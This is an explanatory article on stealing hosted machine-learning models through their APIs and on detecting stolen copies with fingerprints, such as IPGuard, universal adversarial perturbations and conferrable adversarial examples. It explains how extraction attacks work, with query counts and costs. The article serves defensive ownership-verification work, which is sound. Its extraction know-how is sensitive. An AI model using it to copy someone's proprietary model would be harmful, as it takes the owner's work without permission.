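# Detecting stolen copies of a hosted machine-learning model by fingerprinting the original

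## Model stealing through an API and the need for a later check

Model fingerprinting tests whether one machine-learning model derives from another by sending both the same inputs and comparing their outputs. It is mainly useful to companies that sell access to a trained model while keeping the model itself private. A customer can train a new model on the answers it buys. If the customer then opens a competing service, the company cannot inspect the new model's files and can only observe that its answers resemble those of the original.

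In machine learning as a service (MLaaS), a provider trains a model, keeps its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model computes) on its own servers, and lets customers send inputs through an API, a programming interface that other software can call over the internet. Customers usually pay per query. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) attributes the growth of MLaaS to the large datasets, expert knowledge and computing needed to train a good model. Some platforms also sell training. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes training APIs, which customers use to build their own models, from prediction APIs, which return answers from a finished model and are the route for model stealing.

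This kind of access is called black-box access because the customer can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot see the weights. APIs differ in how much they return. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists the options for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. The API may return only the most likely label, that label with a confidence score, the top few labels with their scores, scores for every class, or the logits, which are the raw numbers before the model turns them into probabilities. Many language-model APIs return only text. More detailed output makes it easier for a thief to copy the model and for an owner to test a suspected copy later.

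### How extraction works

In model extraction, someone queries a provider's model (the source model) and trains a new model (the surrogate) on its answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into four stages, which also apply to image classifiers.

The attacker first chooses inputs, which need no labels because the source model will supply them. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes between attackers who start from an existing dataset and those who synthesise queries and refine them using the model's answers. Knockoff Nets, an attack that *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) examines, uses the first approach. The attacker sends images from ImageNet, a large public collection, without knowing the source model's training data, its architecture or what its classes mean.

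An attacker can use fewer queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that this is the same problem as active learning, in which a learner decides which examples to have labelled. In the paper's simplest case, a model outputs "no" below some point on a line and "yes" above it. Finding that point to within an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples, but only about log(1/ε) with a binary search. For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly a thousand queries with random examples and ten with a binary search.

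Next the attacker sends the inputs, stores each one with its answer, and trains the surrogate on the pairs, much as one would train on human-labelled data. When the answers include probabilities, the surrogate can learn to reproduce all of them, not just the most likely label. Engineers call this distillation and routinely use it to compress a large "teacher" model into a smaller "student". It is legitimate if the teacher's owner permits it; otherwise it is a form of extraction.

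Last comes measurement, and there are two things to measure. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the surrogate is right. Fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the source model, right or wrong. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, write the fidelity of a surrogate s to a target t, over n reference inputs, as

fidelity(s) = (1/n) · Σ 1[s(xᵢ) = t(xᵢ)]

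where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The two measures part company wherever the source model errs, because a perfectly faithful surrogate repeats the error.

Extracting a model can take few queries. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier of house-number photographs that was 97.36% accurate. They used 250 of its answers and a large stock of unlabelled photographs to train a surrogate that was 95.82% accurate. A surrogate trained on the same number of answers without the unlabelled photographs reached 79.25%.

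Results for language models are more mixed. Liu and colleagues ran six extraction methods with 1,000 queries each, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 as the source and an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the starting point for the surrogate. The surrogates' average accuracy on six task sets ranged from 55.8% to 61.1%. One method, Model Leeching, keeps only the parsed answer from each response. Its surrogate came within a tenth of a percentage point of the best accuracy, but its text was the least similar to the source model's, scoring 0.073 compared with 0.349 for the most similar surrogate. A surrogate can therefore do well on the tasks even when its text differs greatly from the source's, which is a problem for any test that relies on wording.

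### An early attack on a commercial service

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) made the problem widely known with the attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained models in their own accounts on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML, as stand-ins for a victim's models, and then attacked them.

Amazon's service used logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. For two classes, the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where x is the input and w and β are the secret parameters. Anyone who receives p can compute w·x + β = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each answer gives a linear equation in the unknown parameters. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries that give independent equations are enough to find them all.

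The Amazon model in the test recognised handwritten digits, with ten classes and 64 features, so it had 10 × 65 = 650 parameters. The attack used 650 queries, took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. The extracted model matched the original on every input tested. Extracting a decision tree from BigML took 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes. That attack used the confidence values to tell the tree's branches apart.

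The obvious remedy was to leave out the confidence values. Tramèr and colleagues tried this and could still use labels alone to extract copies of several types of model that agreed with the originals over 99% of the time, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries. These models were very small by later standards. Solving directly for the parameters does not work on large networks, so the attacker has to train a copy instead.

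### Three ways to come by a copy

Extraction, which requires no access to the weights, is only one way to steal a model. An intruder or an employee may take the weights and run them unchanged. A more careful thief modifies them first, for instance by fine-tuning (training a little further on new data) or pruning (deleting weights that contribute little). *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) treats this as the typical case, in which the attacker alters an unauthorised copy without hurting its performance and puts it behind an API.

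If the owner could inspect the suspect's files, they would find that stolen weights matched the original's exactly and that lightly modified ones usually still resembled them. But a surrogate trained on the original model's answers has its own weights, often in a different architecture, and these need not resemble the original's.

Even a surrogate that behaves identically to the original can have different weights. Jagielski and colleagues explain why this is true of networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones to zero. Multiplying everything that goes into such a unit by a positive constant and dividing everything that comes out by the same constant doesn't change what the network computes, and neither does reordering the units. Many different sets of weights therefore define the same function, and deciding in general whether two given sets do so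 is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known.

In practice, surrogates do not fully match the original's behaviour. The same researchers repeatedly extracted a small clothing classifier using its own training images and training procedure. Agreement on test images was 93.4% with fresh random choices in training, and only 93.7% when they reused the original's random choices.

The owner usually cannot inspect the suspect model's files, because the model sits behind its own API. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) describe an owner who knows everything about the source model and can send the suspect a limited number of queries, but does not know the suspect's architecture, how it was made, or what data it was trained on.

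### Why the provider cannot withhold the answers

If a hosted model's answers are good enough to sell, users can generally train a copy on them. Lukas and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot stop users from deriving such surrogate models, since it has to give them access. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved a version of this for one natural defence, occasionally returning a wrong label.

If a two-class service answers any query wrongly with probability at most ρ, where ρ is below one half, an attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. An attack that needs q queries against honest answers then needs at most 8/(1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q/δ) against noisy ones, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. With ρ at 10%, q at 1,000 and δ at 1%, the attacker's bill grows by a factor of at most about 144. In experiments on simple linear classifiers, the cost at Amazon's prices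 rose from $0.09 to $3.65. An error rate of 10% also gives paying customers a wrong answer one time in ten, and the service becomes worthless to them if ρ reaches one half.

The proof does not cover a provider that concentrates the errors on particular inputs, making the majority answer on those inputs wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied one scheme whose noise depends on the input. They found that it held up better against attacks that choose their queries, but failed against ordinary learning from a fixed set of examples.

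Rounding the probabilities that an API returns makes a model slightly harder to steal. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked far better than attacks that use only labels.

Providers can also try to spot extraction while it is under way. In tests by Liu and colleagues, two detectors recognised an attack that generates its questions from templates and follow-ups, but queries drawn from a fixed pool of existing prompts mostly passed for normal traffic. *MISLEADER* (2025) describes the same weakness in MLaaS defences generally. Many rely on an extractor's queries looking unusual, and become unreliable when those queries resemble benign ones.

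The provider of a language model can also alter its output text so that a student model trained on it learns poorly. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine configurations of defences that act on the output and found that most gave limited protection against even the simplest attacker. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, studied one such defence, antidistillation sampling. They showed that whether it counts as effective depends on how many queries the attacker is assumed to make, how much other data they have, and how they use the API. Defences can therefore make extraction harder, and that may be enough against some attackers.

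For the others, the provider needs a check after the fact. Campaigns against language-model providers that became public in 2026 have made this need less hypothetical. The check tells the owner that a theft has happened, but it doesn't protect the model by itself, as Oliynyk and colleagues say of detection in general.

### What the check has to decide

The linkability question is whether a suspect model S derives from a source model M, or whether somebody trained S without access to M or its answers. The person checking has full knowledge of M but can only query S. Derivation covers all the routes above: copied weights, modified weights and training on answers. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) adds that the owner need not prove the two models are identical byte for byte.

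A reference model is one trained independently for the same task as the original, and a test for stolen copies must not flag it. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* defines "independent" as trained from scratch with no access to the original. If two companies each fine-tune the same public base model, their models fall outside that definition, even though neither company copied the other. A test that detects the shared base model could lead to a false accusation.

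High fidelity to M is not enough to show that a suspect model was stolen, because good models for the same task agree on most inputs anyway. If two models are each right on 95% of inputs, then both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 90% of inputs, even if neither was copied from the other.

Jagielski and colleagues measured how often two networks agreed with a source model, an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The first network, trained on ImageNet's own labels without using the source model, agreed with it 93.93% of the time on a measure that uses the five most likely labels. The same kind of network trained on the source model's answers agreed 94.64% of the time. This difference of about 0.7 percentage points is weak evidence for an accusation of theft.

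Surrogates of a single source also differ from one another. Baltz and colleagues extracted a model that predicts income from census data, then made thousands of variants of the surrogate by randomly switching off a small fraction of its units. Agreement with the source stayed high, but at the mildest settings, between 20% and 74% of the people in the data got a different prediction from at least one variant. The variants all come from one surrogate, so the experiment simulates the differences between separate thefts rather than measuring them directly. Still, it suggests that a stolen model can't be relied on to match its source on any particular ordinary input.

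### Adversarial examples, fingerprints and watermarks

A better test uses inputs on which independent models give different answers. Correct answers are of little help because every good model shares them, while mistakes tend to differ from model to model.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model misclassify it. For instance, someone might change a photograph of a cat so slightly that a person would rarely notice, but the model labels it a dog. The change works because it moves the input across the model's boundary between the two classes, and exactly where that boundary lies depends on how the model was trained.

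Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that one made for a given model often fools another. Lukas and colleagues measure transfer to a set of models as the share of them that output a given wrong label t. Attackers have long relied on transfer. Tramèr and colleagues describe work in which a substitute that agreed with its target only about 80% of the time was good enough for crafting inputs that also fooled the target. For an owner, a mistake is evidence of copying if it carries over from the source model to its surrogates but not to reference models. Much of the work on fingerprinting is a search for such mistakes, which Lukas and colleagues call conferrable.

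A fingerprint here is a secret list of inputs and the source model's answers to them, though other behavioural signatures can serve the same purpose. The owner sends the inputs to the suspect model, counts how many of its answers match the recorded ones, and alleges theft if the share of matches reaches a threshold set in advance. Fingerprinting does not change the source model, so an owner can fingerprint a model that has been on sale for years.

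A watermark is a feature the owner adds to the model before any theft. In one common scheme for images, the owner trains the model to give preset wrong answers on a few odd pictures, which may make it less accurate. An owner who picks the wrong answers at random can estimate roughly how often an innocent model would give the same answers by chance. However, Lukas and colleagues note that earlier researchers had already used extraction to defeat at least two such schemes. A plausible reason is that the extractor's queries do not include the odd pictures, so the surrogate does not learn the preset answers.

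Terminology varies, so a paper with "fingerprint" in its title may be about watermarks. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) calls a fingerprint "intrinsic" if it is read from an unmodified model and "invasive" if it is embedded by changing the model. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) states that invasive fingerprinting is also known as model watermarking.

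### How often the test is wrong

At a given threshold, a test's true positive rate is the share of surrogates it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of independent models it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduces it.

The chance that a particular accusation is right depends on both rates and on the share of suspects that are surrogates. Suppose a provider tests 1,000 suspects, of which 10 are surrogates, and the test catches 8 of the 10. At a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags about 50 of the 990 innocent models, so only 8 of about 58 accusations, or about 14%, are right. If the test still catches 8 surrogates but has a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags about one innocent model, and about 89% of the accusations are right.

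A positive result from the same test is more likely to be correct when the provider already had other grounds for suspecting the model than when it found the model by searching the market. If half the suspects it tests are surrogates, about 94% of accusations based on the test with the 5% false positive rate will be right.

Researchers often report the ROC AUC, a single figure that does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen surrogate scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Good ranking is hard to achieve for language models. Liu and colleagues tried DuFFin, a test that asks a finished model diagnostic questions, and it did not consistently score extracted students above unrelated models. Even a test with a very high AUC can rank innocent models first. If 1% of independent models outscore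 every surrogate and the rest score below them all, the AUC is 0.99, but the ten highest-scoring suspects in the example above would all be innocent.

Other tests report a p-value, the probability of evidence at least this strong if the suspect were independent. A p-value of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance that the suspect is innocent. A provider that accused every suspect with a p-value below 0.05 would have the 5% false positive rate of the earlier example, in which 86% of the accusations were wrong.

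Very low false positive rates are also difficult to establish. A test with a true false positive rate of nearly 14% would still clear all of 20 reference models one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, the owner would need the test to clear about 3,000 reference models without a single false positive, and those models would have to resemble the suspects it will be used on.

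## Fingerprints from points on the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its prediction switches from one label to another. Inputs close to the source model's boundary can serve as a fingerprint because a reference model will probably label many of them differently. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) turned this idea into a test, and Zhao and colleagues credit it with pioneering model fingerprinting.

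### How IPGuard makes a fingerprint

For an input x, a network computes a logit Z for each class and outputs the label with the largest one. The input is on the boundary between labels i and j if those two logits tie for the lead:

Zᵢ(x) = Zⱼ(x) ≥ Zₜ(x) for every other label t

Such inputs are so rare among all possible images that random sampling would almost never find one, so IPGuard searches for them. It starts from an image that the source model labels i, picks a different label j, and adjusts the pixels to minimise

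max(0, Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k) + max(0, maxₜ Zₜ(x) − Zᵢ(x))

where t again runs over the other labels. The first term reaches zero when the logit for j exceeds the logit for i by at least k. The second reaches zero when no third label scores higher than i. At that point the model labels the image j, with i as the runner-up, so the image lies just across the boundary between them. The owner has the weights and can compute how each pixel affects the sum, then change the pixels step by step until it is zero. Most searches took only a few steps. The best results came from starting with a training image and choosing the label that the source model considered least likely for it.

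The parameter k sets how far past the boundary the image ends up. Suppose a thief's modifications shift every logit by at most ε. The lead of j over i then shrinks by at most 2ε, so the copy still classifies the image as j if k is greater than 2ε. A larger k lets the fingerprint survive heavier modification, but it also moves the image deeper into the region for j, where independent models are more likely to assign it to j too.

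The owner repeats the search to collect 100 images and records the source model's label for each. IPGuard flags a suspect model if its matching rate, the share of its labels that agree with the recorded ones, reaches a chosen threshold. The suspect's API only has to return labels.

Cao and colleagues also tried an existing method by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest change to an image that will alter a model's answer. It separated copies from independent models about as well as IPGuard, but took around 20 minutes per image on ImageNet, compared with 76 seconds for IPGuard. IPGuard saves time by not limiting the size of the change, and on one dataset its changes were about twice as large on average.

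### Results on modified copies

Cao and colleagues tested one source model for each of three image collections: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet, with 1,000 classes. They modified each model in six ways. The first two fine-tuned either the last layer alone or the whole network. The next two did the same after resetting the last layer to random values. The last two pruned the network by deleting either individual weights or whole filters (groups of weights that detect a pattern), then trained it again. The researchers increased the pruning until accuracy fell by more than three percentage points.

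On CIFAR-10, the copy that had lost 7/16 of its filters matched 71% of the fingerprint. The other 14 copies matched at least 85%, and no independent model matched more than 9%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where every copy matched at least 99% and no independent model matched more than 2%. On ImageNet, every copy matched at least 90% and no independent model matched more than 1%.

The ROC AUC would be 1.0 in all three cases, and would still be 1.0 if the gap were tiny. Cao and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that is higher when the gap is wider. At each threshold from 0 to 1, they took the smaller of the share of copies flagged and the share of independent models cleared, then averaged these values across thresholds. IPGuard scored 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 1.00 on CIFAR-100 and 0.98 on ImageNet.

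On each CIFAR dataset, 50 of the 80 independent models were difficult cases because they had the same architecture as the source model and differed only in their random starting weights. Others were easy to tell apart, such as random forests (collections of decision trees) that were only about 40% accurate on CIFAR-10. None of the 80 was wrongly flagged as a copy, but at 95% confidence the false positive rate could still be as high as nearly 4%. On ImageNet, with only ten independent models, it could be as high as 26%. Cao and colleagues also chose k to give the best results on the same models they reported, whereas a provider would have to choose it before seeing the suspect model.

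They did not test model extraction, citing limited resources, and named distillation as one way an attacker might evade the test.

### Why retrained surrogates escape

A fine-tuned or pruned copy starts with the source model's weights. Changes small enough to preserve its accuracy usually leave most of the decision boundary near its old position, and a suitable k allows for the movement.

A surrogate trained from scratch gets the source model's labels only at the queried points, most of which are ordinary images some distance from the decision boundary. The surrogate's own boundary forms between these points and may roughly follow the original, but an image placed just across the original boundary can easily fall on the wrong side of the new one.

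Peng, Li and colleagues measured this shift in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022). They blended pairs of images from different classes until the source model's two highest confidences were almost equal, which put each blend on that model's decision boundary. Surrogate models were usually clearly more confident in one class for the same blends, so their boundaries lay elsewhere.

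Lukas and colleagues tested IPGuard against retrained surrogates, which were new networks trained on the source model's labels; in the IPGuard tests, retraining meant further training of the stolen network. Lukas and colleagues wrote their own version of IPGuard, made 100 fingerprint images for a CIFAR-10 model, and sent them to surrogates and reference models that had played no part in making the fingerprint. On average, surrogates gave the expected wrong answer on 17.61% of the images and reference models on 16.29%. The ROC AUC was 0.63.

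The exact figure probably depends on the settings. The reference models averaged 16.29%, well above the 9% maximum that Cao and colleagues found for independent models on CIFAR-10, so the two versions of IPGuard evidently did not produce equivalent images. But Peng and colleagues also found IPGuard weak against extraction, with AUCs of 0.83 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet).

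### Universal adversarial perturbations

Peng and colleagues attributed the weakness to using separate adversarial examples, each of which depends on a small part of the decision boundary. They replaced these with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes v that alters a model's answer on most images. The size of v must stay within a set limit, and adding v must change the model's label for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. In their experiments, the patterns changed the label on more than 80% of images.

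A pattern that works on so many images must push them across many parts of the boundary, so it carries information about the boundary's overall shape. Peng and colleagues computed sets of these patterns for source models, surrogates and reference models on Fashion-MNIST, then compared the patterns' main directions. By their measure, the surrogates' patterns differed from the source's about a third as much as the reference models' patterns did.

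The owner cannot compute such patterns for a suspect, because that requires its weights, but can check whether the source model's own pattern works on it. The owner divides the training images into 100 groups, based on how the source model represents them in its last layer, and takes one image from each group so that the sample covers many parts of the boundary. The suspect receives every image twice, once unchanged and once with v added. Its 200 answers form one fingerprint:

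F = [f(x₁), f(x₁ + v), …, f(x₁₀₀), f(x₁₀₀ + v)]

Here f(x) is the suspect's full list of class confidences, so the method uses more output than IPGuard does. Peng and colleagues also tested it on suspects that returned only their top few confidences. There was still a gap between surrogates and reference models when suspects returned only the top confidence. The gap stopped growing once they returned the top three, which together made up almost all of the total confidence.

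### The encoder that compares two models

Adding v may also change a reference model's answers, so the owner needs a way to tell a reference model's response from a surrogate's. Peng and colleagues trained a small network for this, called an encoder, that turns each fingerprint into a vector z. The similarity of two fingerprints, sim, is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

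The owner first trains five surrogates and five reference models to serve as examples. Fingerprints from the source model and its surrogates get one label, and those from reference models get another. Choosing different images from the same groups produces 200 versions of each fingerprint. For fingerprint i, the encoder then minimises

−(1/|P|) · Σ log( e^(sim(zᵢ, zₚ)/τ) / Σ e^(sim(zᵢ, zₐ)/τ) )

where P is the set of other fingerprints with the same label, the outer sum runs over every p in P, the inner sum runs over every fingerprint a other than i, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as fingerprints with the same label move closer together and those with different labels move apart. This is called contrastive learning.

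On CIFAR-10, the average similarity to the source model was at least 0.99 for extracted surrogates, whatever their architecture, while the averages for reference models ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. The gap was smaller on TinyImageNet, where the averages ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 for surrogates and from 0.24 to 0.29 for reference models. The AUC was 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on TinyImageNet. When Peng and colleagues kept the encoder but replaced the universal pattern with a separate perturbation for each image, surrogates and reference models were harder to tell apart, so the encoder alone does not explain the improvement.

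The method also tolerated changes made after extraction. On Fashion-MNIST, every surrogate's similarity stayed above 0.88 after fine-tuning, pruning or storing the weights at lower precision. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples with the correct labels, eventually removed the gap, but by then the surrogate's accuracy had fallen by 17 percentage points. Reference models did not become noticeably more similar to the source model as the overlap in training data rose from 0% to 90%. This matters for companies that train on the same public images.

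### What the 99.99% confidence figure means

Peng and colleagues reported that their method detects theft with more than 99.99% confidence from 20 fingerprints. Each fingerprint uses 200 answers, so the test takes 4,000 queries to the suspect model.

The figure comes from a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. Here the test compares the similarity scores of the suspect's 20 fingerprints with scores from reference models. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's average is no higher than the reference models' average. For surrogates, the mean p-value over 30 repetitions was about one in a billion or lower, far below the 0.0001 that corresponds to 99.99% confidence.

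The test therefore measures how certain the owner can be that this suspect scores above the average reference model. It does not give the method's false positive rate, because all 20 fingerprints come from one suspect and cannot show how much independent models vary.

An independent model can exceed the 99.99% mark if it resembles the source more than most independent models do. Suppose reference models average a similarity of 0.25 and an unusual independent model averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both samples. With 20 fingerprints in each sample, the p-value is about three in a million. More fingerprints would make it even smaller.

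On CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues had 35 reference models left after training the encoder. Even if the method flagged none of them as stolen, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 8% at 95% confidence. They acknowledged that false positives could do harm and suggested that owners gather other evidence before accusing anyone.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Later tests found universal perturbations less reliable against extraction. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* compared several methods on CIFAR-10, using 20 copies for each type of modification and 120 independent models. It also introduced AnaFP, which calculates a separate distance from the boundary for each image instead of using one distance for all. AnaFP estimates the smallest distance at which the fingerprint would survive typical modifications and the largest at which it would still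 distinguish independent models, and discards the image if no distance meets both conditions. The table gives the AUCs.

| Method | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Adversarial training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 0.999 | 0.741 | 0.616 | 0.559 |
| Universal perturbations | 1.000 | 0.868 | 0.783 | 0.679 |
| AnaFP | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.756 |

Choosing the distance carefully nearly solves the problem for fine-tuned copies, but much less so for distilled ones.

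Two differences may help explain why universal perturbations scored 0.679 here and 1.0 in the original experiments. The later paper calculates AUC from the share of fingerprints that a suspect matches, so its version may not have used the encoder. Peng and colleagues also made their surrogates with CloudLeak, an attack that queries the source model with adversarial examples. Those queries reveal more about the boundary than ordinary images do, so a surrogate trained on the answers may copy the boundary more closely.

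Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IrisFP*, tested every method with 200 queries on a mixture of modified and distilled copies. For a ResNet-18 CIFAR-10 model, universal perturbations had an AUC of 0.732 and IPGuard had 0.675. The order was reversed for a MobileNet-V2 CIFAR-10 model, with IPGuard at 0.821 and universal perturbations at 0.749.

Their own method, IrisFP, scored 0.893 and 0.936 on the same two models. It places images near the point where the boundaries between all the classes meet, and groups each image with slightly altered versions that should get different labels. It then keeps the groups that best separate nine copies from nine reference models, all trained by the owner. Against distilled copies of a CIFAR-100 model, IrisFP reached an AUC of 0.927. The selection step may account for part of that score, since three of the nine copies were distilled.

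## How conferrable adversarial examples single out surrogates

An owner using IPGuard makes the fingerprint from the source model alone and does nothing to ensure that a retrained surrogate will give the same answers. Lukas and colleagues presented an alternative at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. The owner first trains several surrogates of their own model, like those a thief might make. The owner then uses a search procedure called the Conferrable Ensemble Method to find mistakes that these surrogates share with the original and that independently trained models don't make.

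### Why a surrogate inherits mistakes

A surrogate and a reference model can have the same architecture and learn from the same photographs, but the reference model learns from the true labels, while the surrogate learns from the source model's answers, including the wrong ones. If the source model is right on 90% of new photographs, a thief who sends it 20,000 of them gets back about 2,000 wrong labels and trains the surrogate to reproduce them.

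Many of these errors follow a pattern. A source model that mistakes cats on grass for dogs will do so repeatedly, and a surrogate trained on its answers will probably make the same mistake on photographs the thief never sent. A reference model trained on the same photographs with correct labels learns that they show cats. The method depends on surrogates repeating the source model's mistakes on new inputs, because a thief's queries will almost never include the altered images in the owner's fingerprint.

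How much the surrogate inherits also depends on the queries. A large network usually labels nearly all of its own training images correctly, so a surrogate trained only on those labels would learn from much the same data as a reference model. A surrogate picks up the source model's errors mainly from its labels for new images, or from probabilities if the API returns them. Probabilities can show that the source model gave a cat image a 30% chance of being a dog, even though it labeled the image correctly.

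### What the owner and the attacker have

As before, the owner knows the source model fully and can only query the suspect. The owner also needs correctly labelled training data and enough computing power to train more models. Lukas and colleagues assume a strong attacker, who may know the source model completely, including its weights, and can choose how to build the surrogate. This attacker could be a dishonest employee or an ordinary customer. The attacker wants a surrogate that is about as accurate as the source model and that the owner's test will not flag.

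The attacker is assumed to lack enough true labels to train an equally good model, since someone who had them would have little reason to steal one. The method also depends on this assumption, because further training on true labels could correct the mistakes that the fingerprint relies on. The assumption is most realistic where labels are expensive, as with medical scans that specialists must read. It is weaker for everyday photographs, because large labelled collections are freely available.

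### The conferrability score

Lukas and colleagues build the conferrability score from two transfer scores, where Transfer(G, x, t) is again the share of models in a set G that label the input x as t:

Confer(x, t) = Transfer(S, x, t) · (1 − Transfer(R, x, t))

Here S is a set of surrogates, R is a set of reference models, and t is the wrong label that the source model gives to the altered image. The score is 1 if every surrogate gives that label and no reference model does. The table shows the score in other cases.

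| Surrogates that give label t | Reference models that give label t | Conferrability score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 17.61% | 16.29% | 0.15 |

The last row uses the average rates that Lukas and colleagues measured for IPGuard's images. An adversarial example scores zero if it fools every model or if it fools no surrogate.

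Middling scores are harder to interpret. If half the surrogates and half the reference models give the wrong label, the image is useless as evidence but still scores 0.25, whereas subtracting one rate from the other would give zero. With the product, an image can score 0.49 only if the surrogates' rate is at least 40 percentage points above the reference models' rate.

### Generating the fingerprint

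The owner begins by training 36 models: 18 surrogates on the source model's labels and 18 reference models on the true labels.

The owner then needs a way to find images with high scores. Counting labels doesn't help much, because changing one pixel slightly will usually leave all 36 labels as they were. The owner therefore works with probabilities, which respond to small changes. For an image x, Surr(x) is the average of the surrogates' class probabilities and Ref(x) is the average for the reference models. For each class t, the owner computes

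Surrₜ(x) · (1 − Refₜ(x))

which is a smooth version of the conferrability score. This calculation joins the 36 models into a single network, the ensemble, and the owner can work out how each pixel affects its output. During the search, the owner also applies dropout at a rate of 0.3, which means randomly setting 30% of the models' outputs to zero. This makes it harder for an image to succeed by exploiting the quirks of a few models.

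The search starts from an ordinary image x and adjusts a copy of it, x′, to minimise a loss with three parts:

α · H(1, maxₜ Eₜ(x′)) − β · H(M(x), M(x′)) + γ · H(M(x′), Surr(x′))

M is the source model, E is the output of the ensemble, and α, β and γ are the weights on each part. H is the cross-entropy, which grows as the second set of probabilities moves away from the first.

The α term shrinks as the ensemble's output for its highest-scoring class rises. It pushes the image towards a label that the surrogates give and the reference models don't. The owner doesn't have to choose the label in advance, because the formula uses whichever class currently scores highest.

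The β term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the source model's output for the altered image moves away from its output for the original. Minimizing the loss therefore turns the image into an adversarial example for the source model.

The γ part shrinks as the surrogates' average output approaches the source model's. It is needed because the ensemble doesn't include the source model. Without this part, the search could settle on a label that all the surrogates assign but the source model does not, and the image would be useless for detecting copying.

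The owner adjusts the image over 300 steps, keeping the change within a fixed limit, ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.025 lets each pixel change by about 6 levels on the usual 0–255 scale. The picture still shows what it showed before, so a reference model should still label it correctly. IPGuard has no such limit. Without one, a cat could end up looking like a dog, and independent models would then agree on the new label too.

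Many searches will not produce a good enough image, so the owner calculates each result's conferrability score, keeps the images that score at least 0.95, and records the source model's label for each.

### What the 0.95 filter requires

If the owner computes the score from labels, with 18 models in each set, an image passes the filter only if all 18 surrogates give the wrong label and none of the 18 reference models do. A single surrogate that doesn't give the wrong label lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944, which is too low to pass. A single reference model that does give it has the same effect, since 1 − 1/18 is also 0.944. The filter would tolerate one exception only if the set where it occurred had at least 20 models.

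When scores are computed from probabilities, an image can pass with slightly less agreement among the surrogates. Suppose 17 surrogates give the wrong label a probability of 100%, while the 18th gives it 45% and gives another class a higher probability. The surrogates' average for the wrong label is then about 97%. The image still passes if the reference models give that label an average probability of no more than about 2%.

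### Testing a suspect

The owner judges a suspect model by its matching rate, as with IPGuard, and needs only the labels that the suspect's API returns. Lukas and colleagues set a separate threshold for each limit on perturbation size, such as 75% for a limit of 0.025.

Suppose we test two suspects with a fingerprint of 100 images made with that limit. One matches 82 of the recorded labels and the other matches 60. The test flags the first as a surrogate and clears the second.

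The verdict on the suspect with 82 matches depends somewhat on which images the owner happened to use. A model that would match just under 75% of all such images has about a 6% chance of matching 82 or more in a random sample of 100. A larger fingerprint would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not show how often independent models exceed 75%.

Matching 60 images also doesn't establish that the other suspect is independent. If reference models usually match about 20, a count of 60 is suspicious, and the suspect may be a surrogate that has lost part of the fingerprint. If reference models often match 55, a count of 60 is only weak evidence of copying.

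### Choosing the threshold

An owner may need a different threshold for a different perturbation size or kind of model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to set one, all of which involve training models and measuring how well they match the fingerprint.

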